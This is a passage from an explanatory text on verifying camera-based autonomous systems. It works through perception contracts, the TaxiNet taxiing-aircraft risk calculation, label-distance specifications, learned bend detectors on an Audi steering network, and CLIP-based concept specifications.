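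Even a high rate of agreement is not enough for the safety proof, which assumes that the contract holds for every image. If all of 10,000 randomly chosen test images satisfied the contract, the violation rate could still be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 in an hour, so the test would not rule out about 11 violations an hour. Many would be harmless, since the allowance covers the worst position in a region and the next image may correct the error, but the proof would not cover a journey that included a violation. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the agreement rate as the probability that the system is safe, because the test images may not follow the distribution that the car will meet.

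Later work applies contracts to harder systems. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) analyses an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through gates. Its method finds the conditions under which the contract supports a safe landing, and can also find conditions under which it may not, such as a sun low on the horizon. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses contracts while the vehicle is running to work out which true states are compatible with the current observation, then chooses an action suited to the riskiest of them. The link between contract and camera is still empirical, because the way the perception system depends on its surroundings is too complex for a proof.

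### The taxiing aircraft, with numbers

A contract either holds or fails, but engineers can also estimate how often each perception error occurs and calculate the risk to the whole system. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. Boeing supplied two requirements based on the taxiway's dimensions. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and keep its heading within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

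Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced both the camera and the network with a table of error rates, whereas Katz and colleagues had shrunk the images for a similar task. Păsăreanu's team divided the aircraft's position into five ranges and its heading into three, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted its outputs. The accompanying table shows the results for heading.

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
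|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A program called PRISM combined these rates with simple models of the controller and the aircraft, and calculated the probability of breaking a requirement within a given number of steps. One calculation took less than a tenth of a second.

The chance of breaking the heading requirement in the first two moves can be calculated by hand from the published rates. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. TaxiNet often reads the heading as left, and the controller corrects by turning right. The chance of a wrong right turn, including those caused by less common errors in position, is 26.6%. The aircraft is now to the right of the line and pointing right. If TaxiNet again reads the heading as left, and the position as central, the controller turns right a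 second time. In the model, this second turn takes the heading past 35 degrees. Its chance is 3.7%, so the chance of breaking the heading requirement in two moves is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard that checks each image at run time. It uses conditions on TaxiNet's neurons that tend to hold when the network's estimate is off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees, somewhat like the neural activation patterns described earlier. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures it stops. About 82% of the images passed, and TaxiNet was more accurate on those. At the error rates for these images, the chance of breaking the heading requirement in two moves falls to about 0.4%. They suggest that a local robustness check could also serve as a guard if it were fast enough. A norm-ball proof would then be one component of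 a system-level argument, and its value would depend on how well it predicts errors.

The 1% depends on the assumption that errors in successive images are independent, but images taken a moment apart usually show the same patch of taxiway in the same light. If glare made TaxiNet read every heading as left, the same calculation would give a 29% chance of breaking the requirement in two moves. Păsăreanu and colleagues say they assume representative images and unchanging conditions, and they call relaxing these assumptions an important task.

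The table shows zero cases of TaxiNet reading a left heading as right in 2,101 images, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 0.14%. The study calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but only for four steps before reaching a two-hour limit, and it left out transitions that never occurred in the data.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) also builds a model of perception from samples, but adds a separate step that checks whether the guarantee holds in the environment where the system will operate. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) keeps the images in the proof. It uses geometric transformations instead of pixel balls to describe what the camera might see, and bounds the states the system can reach.

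### Tolerating harmless confusions

Between a full system requirement and a norm ball lie specifications that add some knowledge of the task to the network's output. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, observe that a self-driving car may be able to mistake a dog for a cat, but not a tree for another car. They give each pair of labels a distance d(i, j) and require, for an image with true label i, that

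> Σⱼ d(i, j) P(j | x) ≤ ε,

where P(j | x) is the probability that the network assigns to label j. Suppose the distance from "truck" to "ship" is 0.2, the distance from "truck" to "cat" is 0.9, and ε is 0.23. A network that is certain a truck is a ship passes with 0.2. One that gives "truck" 70% and "cat" 30% fails with 0.27, although its answer is right.

For CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues took the distances from WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning, and chose ε = 0.23 so that different vehicles would count as similar, as would different animals. Although the two networks they compared had similar test accuracy, they verified the property on 93.5% of test images for one and 84.3% for the other.

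This specification defines truth using the dataset's labels and a lexical database, but similarity of meaning is a poor measure of danger. A network could call every truck an aeroplane and still satisfy the specification. A distance table based on what the car would do after each mistake would be better, but somebody would have to analyse the car first. Qin and colleagues did this for a very simple system that reads two handwritten digits and adds them. They required the expected error in the sum to be at most 1, so reading a 7 as an 8 matters less than reading it as a 1.

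Both specifications still apply only inside norm balls around test images, so the coverage problem remains.

### Learned detectors on an Audi network

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020), Cheng, Huang and colleagues tried to learn the input set from human labels. They examined an Audi network that takes a camera image and suggests the next point for the car to drive towards. A natural requirement is that the network must never suggest steering strongly to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. The limit on steering is a simple condition on the output. To recognise the bend in an image, they trained a small detector on images that people had labelled according to whether the road bends right.

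The detector reads the values of neurons near the end of the Audi network instead of the image, so a verifier only has to analyse the last few layers. It looks for neuron values that make the detector report a right bend while the network steers left. Cheng and colleagues limited the search to values within the ranges that occurred on the training images, which came from a stretch of the German A9 motorway. In operation, a monitor has to warn when a value leaves those ranges, because the proof no longer applies.

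They could prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right, but not that it never suggests driving straight on, and they suspected a limitation of the network itself. For some other properties, such as traffic in a neighbouring lane, the detector did little better than random guessing, probably because the network had discarded that information before its last layers as unnecessary for steering.

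The ground truth comes from people's labels, but the proof relies on the detector's approximation of them. Cheng and colleagues allow for the detector's mistakes by weakening the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image has the property and the detector misses it. Because γ is a share of all images, it can be much smaller than the detector's miss rate on images with the property. If 10% of images show a right bend and the detector misses 5% of those, γ is 0.5%, but the proof leaves out one in twenty images of right bends.

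Those omitted bends may also be the most dangerous. The detector and the steering output use the same neurons, so if a shadow prevents the network's earlier layers from registering a bend, the detector will probably miss it and the car will probably steer wrongly. The proof can still succeed, because it only covers images on which the detector reports a bend. A detector trained separately on the images would share fewer of these failures, but the verifier would have to analyse two complete networks.

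### Concepts from vision-language models

Training a detector for every property takes many labelled images. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) proposes getting the properties from text instead. CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, and a picture's list is usually close to that of a phrase that describes it. An engineer could therefore write a requirement such as "if the network answers 'truck', the image must match 'metal' better than 'fur'". The paper provides a formal language for statements about concepts and uses CLIP's representation of images as a stand-in for that of the network under test. A later case study, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs* (2025), covers finding faults and checks during operation.

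Such a requirement is easy to read and can express knowledge that no pixel distance captures. But "metal" in the proof means whatever CLIP associates with the word, which depends on the captions in its training data. *If CLIP Could Talk* (2024) found that different vision-language models represent similar concepts differently and prioritize different attributes. It also cites earlier evidence that these representations often do not rest on visual attributes such as colour and shape. A network could therefore satisfy the requirement when one vision-language model is used to interpret it and violate it when another is used. To decide which interpretation is right, somebody would have to compare the models' judgements with people's on actual images, and the result would again hold only for images like those compared.
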